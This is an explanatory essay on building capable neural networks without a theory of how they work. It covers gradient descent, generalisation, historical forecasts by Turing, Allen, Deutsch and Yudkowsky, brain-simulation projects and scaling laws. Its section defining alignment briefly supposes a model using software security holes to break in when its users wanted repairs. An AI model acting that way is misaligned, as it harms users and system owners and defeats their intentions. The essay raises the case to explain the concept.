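# Building Capable AI Systems Without a Theory of How They Work, and What Follows for Alignment

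## What it means to understand a system, and how one can be built without it

Most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic procedure. Engineers write that procedure and choose the examples it runs on, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network translates a sentence or finds an error in a program, and they mostly cannot say what those steps are. Many twentieth-century thinkers expected a science of the brain, or of intelligence in general, to come before human-level machines. Capable machines arrived without that science, so how much anyone needs to understand about such a system to build it, and how much to make it safe, is now a practical question.

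### How training sets the numbers

A neural network consists of many small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights, and in doing so it can produce feature detectors that no programmer designed. In an image network, for example, the first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

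Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A network with a single weight is enough to show the whole procedure. Let the network be y = wx, and let there be one training example, x = 2 and y = 6. With squared error the loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. The rule is

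new w = old w − 0.1 × slope,

where 0.1 is the step size, or learning rate. Training starts at w = 0. The output there is 0, the loss is 36 and the slope is −24, so the rule moves the weight to 2.4. At 2.4 the loss is 1.44 and the slope is −4.8, which gives a new weight of 2.88. The next value is 2.976, and the weight goes on approaching 3. Nobody typed in the answer, or the instruction to divide 6 by 2.

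A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from the same procedure. It takes text split into short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss on one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers first run the procedure on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further. It includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The reward may come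 from the preferences of human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

A model with hundreds of billions of weights has a slope for each one, and a standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes them all together. Training still updates each weight by subtracting the step size times the slope, with some refinements whose formulas are just as explicit. But the finished weights are harder to interpret than the one in the small example, which is 3 and means "multiply by three". A single weight in a language model has no such meaning, because its effect depends on a vast number of others.

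*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes the same contrast in networks that recognise objects in pictures. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

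### What a low loss leaves open

Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs it was not trained on, and the loss does not determine it. The one-weight network's single training example fits both y = 3x and y = x + 4. Given x = 5, the network answers 15, which is right if the true relation is y = 3x, but the right answer is 9 if it is y = x + 4. Large networks have the same problem with real data. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions a well-known finding that image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a network can do well in training by relying partly on the grass.

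A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its alignment is whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. For example, a model that can find security holes in software has that capability whether it repairs the holes or uses them to break in. If its users wanted repairs, breaking in would be a failure of alignment. Both capability and alignment depend on generalisation, because nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet.

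### Machines that their makers cannot describe

The idea that people might build a machine without being able to say how it works is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered which machines should count when asking whether machines can think. He wanted to include a machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they had used a largely experimental method. He then limited the question to digital computers for other reasons, but he returned to the idea at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims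 for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Alan Turing used a small program to show that watching a machine is a poor substitute for having a clear picture of how it works. The program ran on the computer at Manchester, used only 1,000 units of storage, and returned one sixteen-figure number when given another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number not yet tried.

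Seventy-five years later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described AI systems in similar terms in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. In Olah's version, given in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), the network's design is a scaffold and the training objective is the light that the circuits grow towards.

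The gardening metaphor fits the division of labour between developers and the training process well. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The metaphor misleads in one respect, because a developer can look up every value inside a network, while a gardener cannot look up the state of every cell in a plant.

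### Complexity rather than secrecy

Many companies keep their models' weights private, while others release them for download as "open-weight" models. But even engineers with complete access to a neural network have the same difficulty understanding it as everyone else. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain that a trained network is produced from an architecture, a dataset, a loss to reduce, and an update rule with its starting values and settings. All of these are explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and intermediate value at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write. Nguyen compares this with physics, where equations model a material thing and may fit it badly. A neural network is itself mathematics, so this source of error is absent.

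Trained networks are hard to understand because they are complex. The weights affect one another's changes throughout training, and the data has no simple description as a whole, although anyone with access can read any item in it. Lillicrap and Kording use two games to explain why this obstacle might be permanent. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have been writing instruction books for a long time. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most of what a capable network contains is similarly hard to reduce to a few rules, because the detail comes from the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but no principle generates that list. There may therefore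 be no short description of a trained network that could also do the network's work.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect the complexity to hide regularities, as in a gas, where nobody can follow the molecules but temperature and pressure obey simple laws. Lillicrap and Kording had already rejected that comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Simon and colleagues want laws for coarse quantities, such as how well a network will perform after training, and say their theory should not try to describe everything. Such laws could exist even if there is no short account of why a network labels a particular picture a cat. Whether they count as "understanding" depends largely on what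 a person wants to be able to do with them.

### Five kinds of understanding

When people complain that nobody understands neural networks, they can mean that any one of several things is missing. All of them are available for the one-weight network.

| Kind of understanding | What it is | In the one-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the recipe | Knowing the ingredients and steps that produce the system | The formula y = wx, the example, the update rule and the step size |
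| Empirical regularity | A measured pattern that allows forecasts, with no account of why it holds | Each step divides the loss by 25 |
| Mechanistic explanation | An account of which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how | The weight triples the input |
| First-principles theory | A theory that derives the system's properties from how it is made and trained | The update rule implies that each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 0.2 |
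| Guarantee | A proof that a stated property holds for every case within a stated range | Training approaches 3 from any starting weight, for any step size above 0 and below 0.25 |

People usually understand a system in some ways but not others, as with baking. They made bread from recipes for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Bakers also knew a regularity, that dough rises faster in a warm room, and could plan their mornings around it. Biologists later found that yeast cells turn sugar into carbon dioxide and that the stretchy protein in the dough traps the gas. This mechanism explains why bread rises, but a baker can't use it alone to predict how high tomorrow's loaf will be. That would take a theory for calculating the height from the flour, water, yeast and temperature, and bakers manage without one. A guarantee may need no biology. A baker who weighs every loaf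 and holds back any under 400 grams can promise that nothing on the shelf is lighter, but not that the bread tastes good or is safe to eat.

Large neural networks are similarly understood only in part. Their developers know exactly how to build them. They also have some good regularities, above all the "scaling laws" that forecast a bigger network's loss from the losses of smaller ones. Mechanistic explanations exist only for fragments of these networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, has a high standard for understanding. Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

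OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a part of a model that comes close to being understood. Researchers trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then looked for the part of a model that closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. They found a few connections that detect the opening mark, record its type and copy it to the end. This part still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task when those connections are deleted. The models were far smaller than leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

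First-principles theory covers simplified networks and certain limiting cases. The networks people most want guarantees for have the fewest. Formal verification means proving, in steps a machine can check, that a system or a proof meets an exact specification. Nguyen writes that it is hard to scale to modern networks, or else works mainly where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. In his view, thorough testing and monitoring now fill the role that prior understanding plays in a field like aeronautics.

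### Two claims about what understanding is needed for

People who say that AI requires understanding have meant two different things. The necessity claim is that human-level AI cannot be built until the brain, or intelligence in general, is understood. Theory-first alignment is the view that powerful AI cannot be made safe until there is a theory of how such systems think and form goals. Each has its own arguments and defenders, and theory-first alignment does not follow from the necessity claim. Even if building human-level AI did require a theory of intelligence, that theory might explain how a system reasons and plans without explaining which goals a particular course of training will give it. Or people might be able to keep the system safe by restricting what it can reach, without a theory of its goals. Theory-first alignment could also be true if the necessity claim is false, because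 a method can be good enough to produce a working system but not good enough to make it safe.

For centuries, bakers with a good recipe for rye bread sometimes poisoned their customers because the grain carried ergot, a fungus that nobody had connected with the illness. Once people linked the illness to the dark growths among the grain, they could sort them out, even without a complete science of bread or the chemistry of the poison. So the example does not favour theory-first alignment, because the bakers had only needed to know what caused the illness.

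It is harder to know whether AI will be as forgiving. Developers can train capability against a score, and they can see at once when a program fails to run. Alignment has to hold in situations that nobody has scored, and a good record doesn't show how a system will behave in them, because more than one kind of system could have produced that record, just as more than one rule fit the example x = 2, y = 6.

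## The prediction that AI would need a science of the mind first

In 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, some capable thinkers still held that AI would need a science of the mind first. They disagreed about what was missing. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought human-level AI required a theory of human cognition. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought it required advances in philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and its dangers since the early 2000s, thought it required an insight into what intelligence is. All of them doubted that bigger computers would make up for the missing understanding.

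### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outrun all human abilities around 2045. Kurzweil calls that moment the singularity, and he bases the date on the exponential improvement of computing. Their argument has this structure:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster computers.
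2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Such understanding grows slowly, and more slowly the deeper it goes.
4. So human-level AI is a long way off, and will probably not arrive by 2045.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding a natural system slows as scientists go further into it, because they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories further. They called this the "complexity brake". They also argued that progress on the brain is irregular, with occasional insights between long stretches of laboratory work, so nobody can project it forward as they can the speed of a chip.

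Allen and Greaves considered ways around the need for brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, lists two, which are duplicating a brain and building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that duplication would fail because even a good scan does not show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from an anatomical diagram alone. They argued that building from scratch would fail because AI research seemed far from success and the complexity brake would slow it too. AI Impacts thought their article gave too little evidence to judge how fast brain science or AI research would progress.

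### Deutsch: skyscrapers that learn to fly

Deutsch had no doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with the full range of human mental abilities, was possible. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, brains included, given enough time and memory. But in his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. His reasons come to this:

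1. An AGI is a program that can create new explanations, as people do.
2. Programmers cannot specify in advance an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.
3. An automated search cannot find the program for them, because whatever judges the candidates would need the very ability that the search is looking for.
4. So somebody must first work out how minds create explanations, which is a problem for philosophy.

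Deutsch's example was dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. He argued that programmers who give a machine a list of acceptable explanations have already done the creative work themselves. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess and criticise their guesses, and that nobody extracts theories from data. He therefore thought training a machine with rewards was as hopeless as treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. In the full version, published by *Aeon Magazine*, he wrote that hoping for an AGI without understanding it in detail is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough".

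He thought a single missing idea might be enough, because humans have the ability and apes do not, even though their DNA differs by a relatively small amount. But he said the idea would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

### Yudkowsky: calculators in a world without arithmetic

"Artificial Addition" (2007) is a parable. Yudkowsky imagines people who can add by instinct, as real people can see by instinct, but who have no idea how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing in a huge table of sums. The machines work for numbers up to a hundred and give an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Experts expect it to take a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old. Onlookers suggest typing in more sums, or waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain, or training a neural network that will do arithmetic although its makers never learn how. Nobody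 sets out to discover what addition is. The reasoning behind the story is roughly as follows:

1. A machine can do arithmetic in general only if its design contains the rules, since a store of answers does not extend to new sums.
2. People who do not know the rules cannot tell which designs contain them, so all their schemes for avoiding the problem are guesses.
3. Intelligence is like arithmetic in this respect.
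4. So people who want to build AI should look for the missing insight, and attempts to get round it will probably fail.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (2008), which recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He added that it is hard to build a flying machine if you understand only that birds magically fly, and that you need the concept of lift.

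### The premise that failed

All these arguments assume that someone must understand a mechanism for intelligence before a machine can have it. A search process removes this requirement. It tries variants, scores them and keeps those that score better, so the person running it needs to know how to score results but not how to achieve them. Natural selection is such a process, and it produced human brains without anyone understanding how they work.

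Evolution was therefore already a counterexample to the strictest form of the necessity claim when it was first stated. It was still unclear whether people could complete such a search with the time and computing power they had. Evolution worked by blind variation and took more than three billion years. Gradient descent needs far less computation because it calculates which way to change each weight. To learn the slopes of the loss by trial in a network with a billion weights, a program would have to nudge the weights one at a time and run the network about a billion times. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of three runs. The method still needed large computers and a great deal of data, but developers found that the loss fell steadily as they supplied more of both.

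Deutsch had raised the harder problem of where the score comes from. He was right that a search for a program that can hold a conversation needs a judge, and that an automatic judge of conversation would have to be intelligent already. Training a language model avoids this problem because people have already written the text. The training program only has to compare the model's prediction with the word that a person wrote next, which takes no intelligence. In mathematics, too, a judge can lack the ability it is judging, because a simple program can check every step of a proof that it could never have found.

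Deutsch could answer that a score for predicting text rewards only imitation, but his own theory of human origins makes this a weak answer. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that early humans evolved creativity because it let them copy their elders, not because it let them innovate, which hardly anybody did for hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody can copy a complicated action, such as preparing a fire, without guessing what each part of it is for. On this account, natural selection rewarded faithful copying and produced minds that could explain things. That does not prove that training on text does the same, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that rewarding imitation can produce only imitation.

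In the same essay, Deutsch asked whether people could evolve an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history because it would cause vast suffering along the way, but he did not say there that it was impossible. He also predicted that programmers would have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers kept using that technique, and it produced the language models that Deutsch now uses.

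The brain is also evidence that a builder may need to specify little. In his reply to Allen, excerpted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The design must therefore be highly repetitive, and much of the remaining detail comes from experience, which an AI system can have too. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* develops the related hypothesis that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms, and that little is innate beyond the machinery for learning and reward. This hypothesis builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform structure. If so, people who wanted a capable machine needed a good learning procedure more than a theory of the adult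 mind. The hypothesis may well understate what is innate, however. Kurzweil still wanted to study the brain's modules and use what he learned to guide AI, although he remarked that much of AI had advanced without significant insight of that kind.

### What Yudkowsky had denied

Readers still argue about whether Yudkowsky's posts were wrong. His defenders say he was attacking people who trusted neural networks merely because brains contain neurons. They also read his complaint about mysterious AI as being about safety, since he thought nobody could expect good results from a machine that nobody understood. He never called the search route impossible, and in 2008 he granted that an exact mechanical copy of the brain would work, as would evolving an AI by natural selection.

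His critics point out that he listed powerful computers running the best available neural network algorithms alongside hopes that intelligence would emerge from the internet or from a large enough store of facts. He wrote that all of these were ways to make yourself believe you could build an AI without understanding intelligence. The remark about birds and lift is also about whether the machine will fly at all, not about safety.

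A compromise reading is that he thought building without understanding was inefficient. Gradient descent fits this quite well, because it uses enormous amounts of data and computing to find what a person with the right theory might have written down directly. This reading of the posts is defensible, but if understanding only makes the work more efficient, the important question is how much more data and computing the work takes without it, and he treats that question as a joke in the parable. One of the parable's foolish onlookers predicts that working calculators will arrive in the year computers match the brain's power. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this type of forecast about AI in 1997, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made another around 2009. Their method served them better than searching for a missing insight would have. The arithmetic example is also weaker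 now, because a small network has learned a form of addition from examples, using a method that researchers worked out only afterwards.

Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had gone further than he expected, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was somewhat smarter than he had thought the technology would get. Others were surprised too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said in a 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human-made data could lead this far.

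Allen and Greaves's forecast could still prove correct, since 2045 has not arrived and people can dispute whether any present system is human-level in every respect. But their argument no longer supports it. They thought AI was so brittle that it could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One commenter in the 2011 discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* replied that by the time a machine could make that inference, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Chatbots now make that inference easily, and nobody had to write a theory of common sense first.

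### What happened to the brain-first programmes

Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. Neuroscience did move slowly, even with a great deal of money behind it.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a 2009 talk that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union then chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of its flagship research programmes, and it ran from 2013 to 2023. The early plans included a budget of more than a billion euros and, at the end, a simulation of the whole brain. In 2014 several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned from simulating the brain to building tools for brain researchers. It spent about 600 million euros, roughly two thirds of it from the EU.

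The Human Brain Project produced useful results, including a detailed atlas of the brain's regions, a shared computing platform named EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits, and models of individual epilepsy patients' brains that may help surgeons decide where to operate. It did not produce a simulated human brain. In 2015 Markram and colleagues, working mainly in a separate Swiss project, published a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. During the Human Brain Project's ten years, AI advanced from labelling photographs to GPT-4 without a simulated brain to work from.

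Size is only part of the difficulty. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, after years of tracing cells through electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody can simulate everything the worm does. The best models reproduce only some of its behaviour. One from 2024 uses 136 of the neurons to move a simulated body towards food.

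A wiring map leaves out how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how both change with experience. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they are not wired to. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often did not travel as researchers would predict from the anatomy, partly because of those chemicals. This counts against an early reply to Allen, Cannon's (2011) *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, which argued that people could scan and simulate systems they did not understand. Cannon was right that capable machines did not require understanding, but nobody has built one by scanning, and a wiring diagram has so far not been enough to simulate the worm.

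In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether a lack of data was all that held neuroscientists back, using a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in 1970s computers, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. The simulation let them record every transistor at every moment, which no one can do with a brain. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip.

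One method is to damage a part and see which ability disappears. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors performs an elementary operation that one game happened to need and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specialised for Donkey Kong. Other methods measured how the activity of different parts rose and fell together. These found plenty of structure, but none of them revealed the chip's design, with its registers, its arithmetic unit and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. Some methods may work better on brains than on microprocessors, but the result suggests that a brain-first programme could have collected as much data as its researchers wanted and still not produced a theory.

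### What neuroscience did give AI

AI did take some ideas from the study of the brain. The artificial neuron comes from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who simplified nerve cells into units that add up their inputs and fire above a threshold. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to find cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that respond to such an edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a neural network on these cells in 1980. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar design by backpropagation in 1989, and the resulting convolutional networks later made computers good at recognising images.

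Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward. It later contributed to neuroscience, because one of its formulas describes how dopamine cells respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in 2015, stored its experiences and later trained on them again. Its makers connected this method with the way the hippocampus of a resting rat replays recent events.

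Neuroscience gave AI researchers useful but very coarse hints about what to build. Someone can take the idea of a layered network from the visual cortex without knowing how the cortex recognises objects. Backpropagation, which these networks depend on for training, did not come from observing brains, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains could carry it out in its standard form.

### The replies that remain

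Deutsch has not changed his mind. In a conversation transcribed as Sana's *David Deutsch*, he says that language models are very useful and that he now writes perhaps twice as fast, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Asked what would be a sign of AGI, he says it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. If only a theory can count as a sign, nothing a machine did could refute the claim that AGI requires such a theory, so the claim is no longer a prediction.

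Elsewhere, Deutsch has accepted a real test of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model solves quantum gravity, the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum theory, and can explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He emphasizes the choice of problem because he thinks human thinking is mainly about deciding what to care about, and only secondarily about carrying it out.

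No model has passed that test. Solving a famous problem that people had set would meet only half of it, because the machine would not have chosen the problem. Still, this version of his view is narrower than the one from 2012, and researchers can test it without waiting for a theory of quantum gravity. They could let a system choose its own questions in physics or biology and see whether other scientists find the answers worth building on.

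Another reply is that these systems need far more data than a child, which is true for language. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Including eyesight changes the comparison. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Either way, the reply supports the claim that search is wasteful, but not that it cannot work. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has measured progress in data efficiency by limiting competitors to training on 100 million words or fewer.

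LeCun also concludes from the example of the child that AI systems should learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their own actions. After many years at Meta he founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this approach, and in 2026 he still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his design, a network is given part of a scene and predicts a compressed description of the rest, rather than every pixel. The description leaves out whatever nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

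Even if LeCun is right, it does not follow that building AI requires a science of the mind first. He would also train his networks by gradient descent, and nobody would write down the mechanisms they end up with. He disagrees with the makers of language models about what to train and on which data. Researchers can test that disagreement by giving both kinds of system the same tasks in a physical setting and comparing how well they do.

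## Forecasting performance with scaling laws

Decades before neural networks could hold a conversation, speech researchers argued about whether a machine needs a theory of its task. IBM founded a speech recognition group in 1972, partly because it feared that computers would soon be fast enough for everybody, and speech recognition was expected to need a great deal of computing. The information theorist Frederick Jelinek took over the group that summer. As Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), only four of its members knew anything about speech.

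For a recording A, their program looked for the string of words W that maximized P(A|W) × P(W). P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say W. "The dog's tail" and "the dog's tale" sound identical, so only P(W) can distinguish them.

The team assumed that estimating P(W) would require some English grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, told them "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never did. Instead, the team recorded how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text, and used counts of shorter sequences where three-word ones were rare. By 1984 the program could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary about as fast as people read them aloud, if the readers paused between words. Jelinek's group kept hoping that grammar would help, but adding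 parts of speech to the counts did not improve the predictions.

The group also coined two terms that researchers still use. It called whatever supplied P(W) a "language model", and today's large language models do the same job with a neural network instead of the table of counts. "Perplexity" measures how hard the next word is to predict. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing among seven equally likely words.

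In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. An anonymous reviewer rejected its first results, writing "The crude force of computers is not science." For some years the evidence was mixed. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that learned from 2.2 million pairs of sentences. In US government tests in 1993 it scored 0.580 out of 1 for fluent English, against 0.540 for Systran, a leading commercial program that relied on hand-written rules. But it scored only 0.670 for conveying the meaning, against Systran's 0.743. Candide also contained some linguistics, such as a step that rearranged "my aunt's pen" into an order closer to French.

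By 2005 the statistical systems were far ahead. The US standards agency NIST (2005) scored translations of Arabic news by counting the word sequences they shared with human translations. Google's statistical system got 0.513, IBM's 0.465 and Systran's 0.108. NIST warned that no single score measures every aspect of a translation, but the scoring alone can't explain a gap this large. Google was using IBM's general approach with much more text. Och explained in *Statistical machine translation live* (2006) that his team at Google gave the computer billions of words, while rule-based programs needed linguists to define vocabularies and grammars.

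### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a general rule from cases like these. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and somebody overtakes them with a general method that can use more computation. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation, which makes far more of it available in slightly more time than a research project takes. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of moves. Many researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people do not play that way. The same pattern occurred in Go twenty years later.

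The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human insight had only moved elsewhere. The designers of convolutional networks, for example, build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. They had not built in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, and Brooks thought this was why one network classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He considered supplying enough examples to teach colour constancy another way of adding human knowledge. He also thought Sutton ignored how much power computation uses, since a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs only 20.

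Brooks was right that people put a lot of thought into architectures and training data. But the necessity claim requires that thought to include a theory of intelligence. Knowing that a cat in the corner of a picture is still a cat is far from a theory of how anyone recognises cats. Most of the other thought isn't theoretical either. Simon and colleagues, who want and expect a theory of deep learning, admit that researchers still find training methods largely by trial and error.

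### Power laws for the loss

Sutton's rule is too vague for planning. A company deciding whether to spend ten times as much on its next model needs to know how much better the model will be. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found a way to estimate this. They trained language models ranging in size from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss on text held back from training.

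The loss followed power laws, which means that multiplying the size of the model by some factor always multiplied the loss by a corresponding factor. If N is the number of weights (leaving out those that only encode tokens and their positions) and data is plentiful, the loss is

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Because these exponents are small, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. But the trends were remarkably steady, and some held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

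Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower ones. This supports Sutton, at least among transformers of ordinary proportions. Most reasonable choices gave nearly the same result, so engineers could choose the number of layers without a theory of what layers do.

### Dividing the budget between size and data

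Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in computation on model size. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and be trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on the same number.

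The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, so that with ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They blamed the error partly on the step size used in training, which developers normally shrink on a schedule over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been on a schedule planned to end there. Their models were also mostly small, and the trend bends slightly for larger ones. Pearce and Song argued in 2024 that much of the error came instead from leaving some of the weights out of N. Without a theory of why the laws hold, nobody could have known beforehand that such details would matter, and some of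 the most expensive models in the world were about four times too large for the computation used to train them.

Hoffmann and colleagues expressed the loss in a new formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

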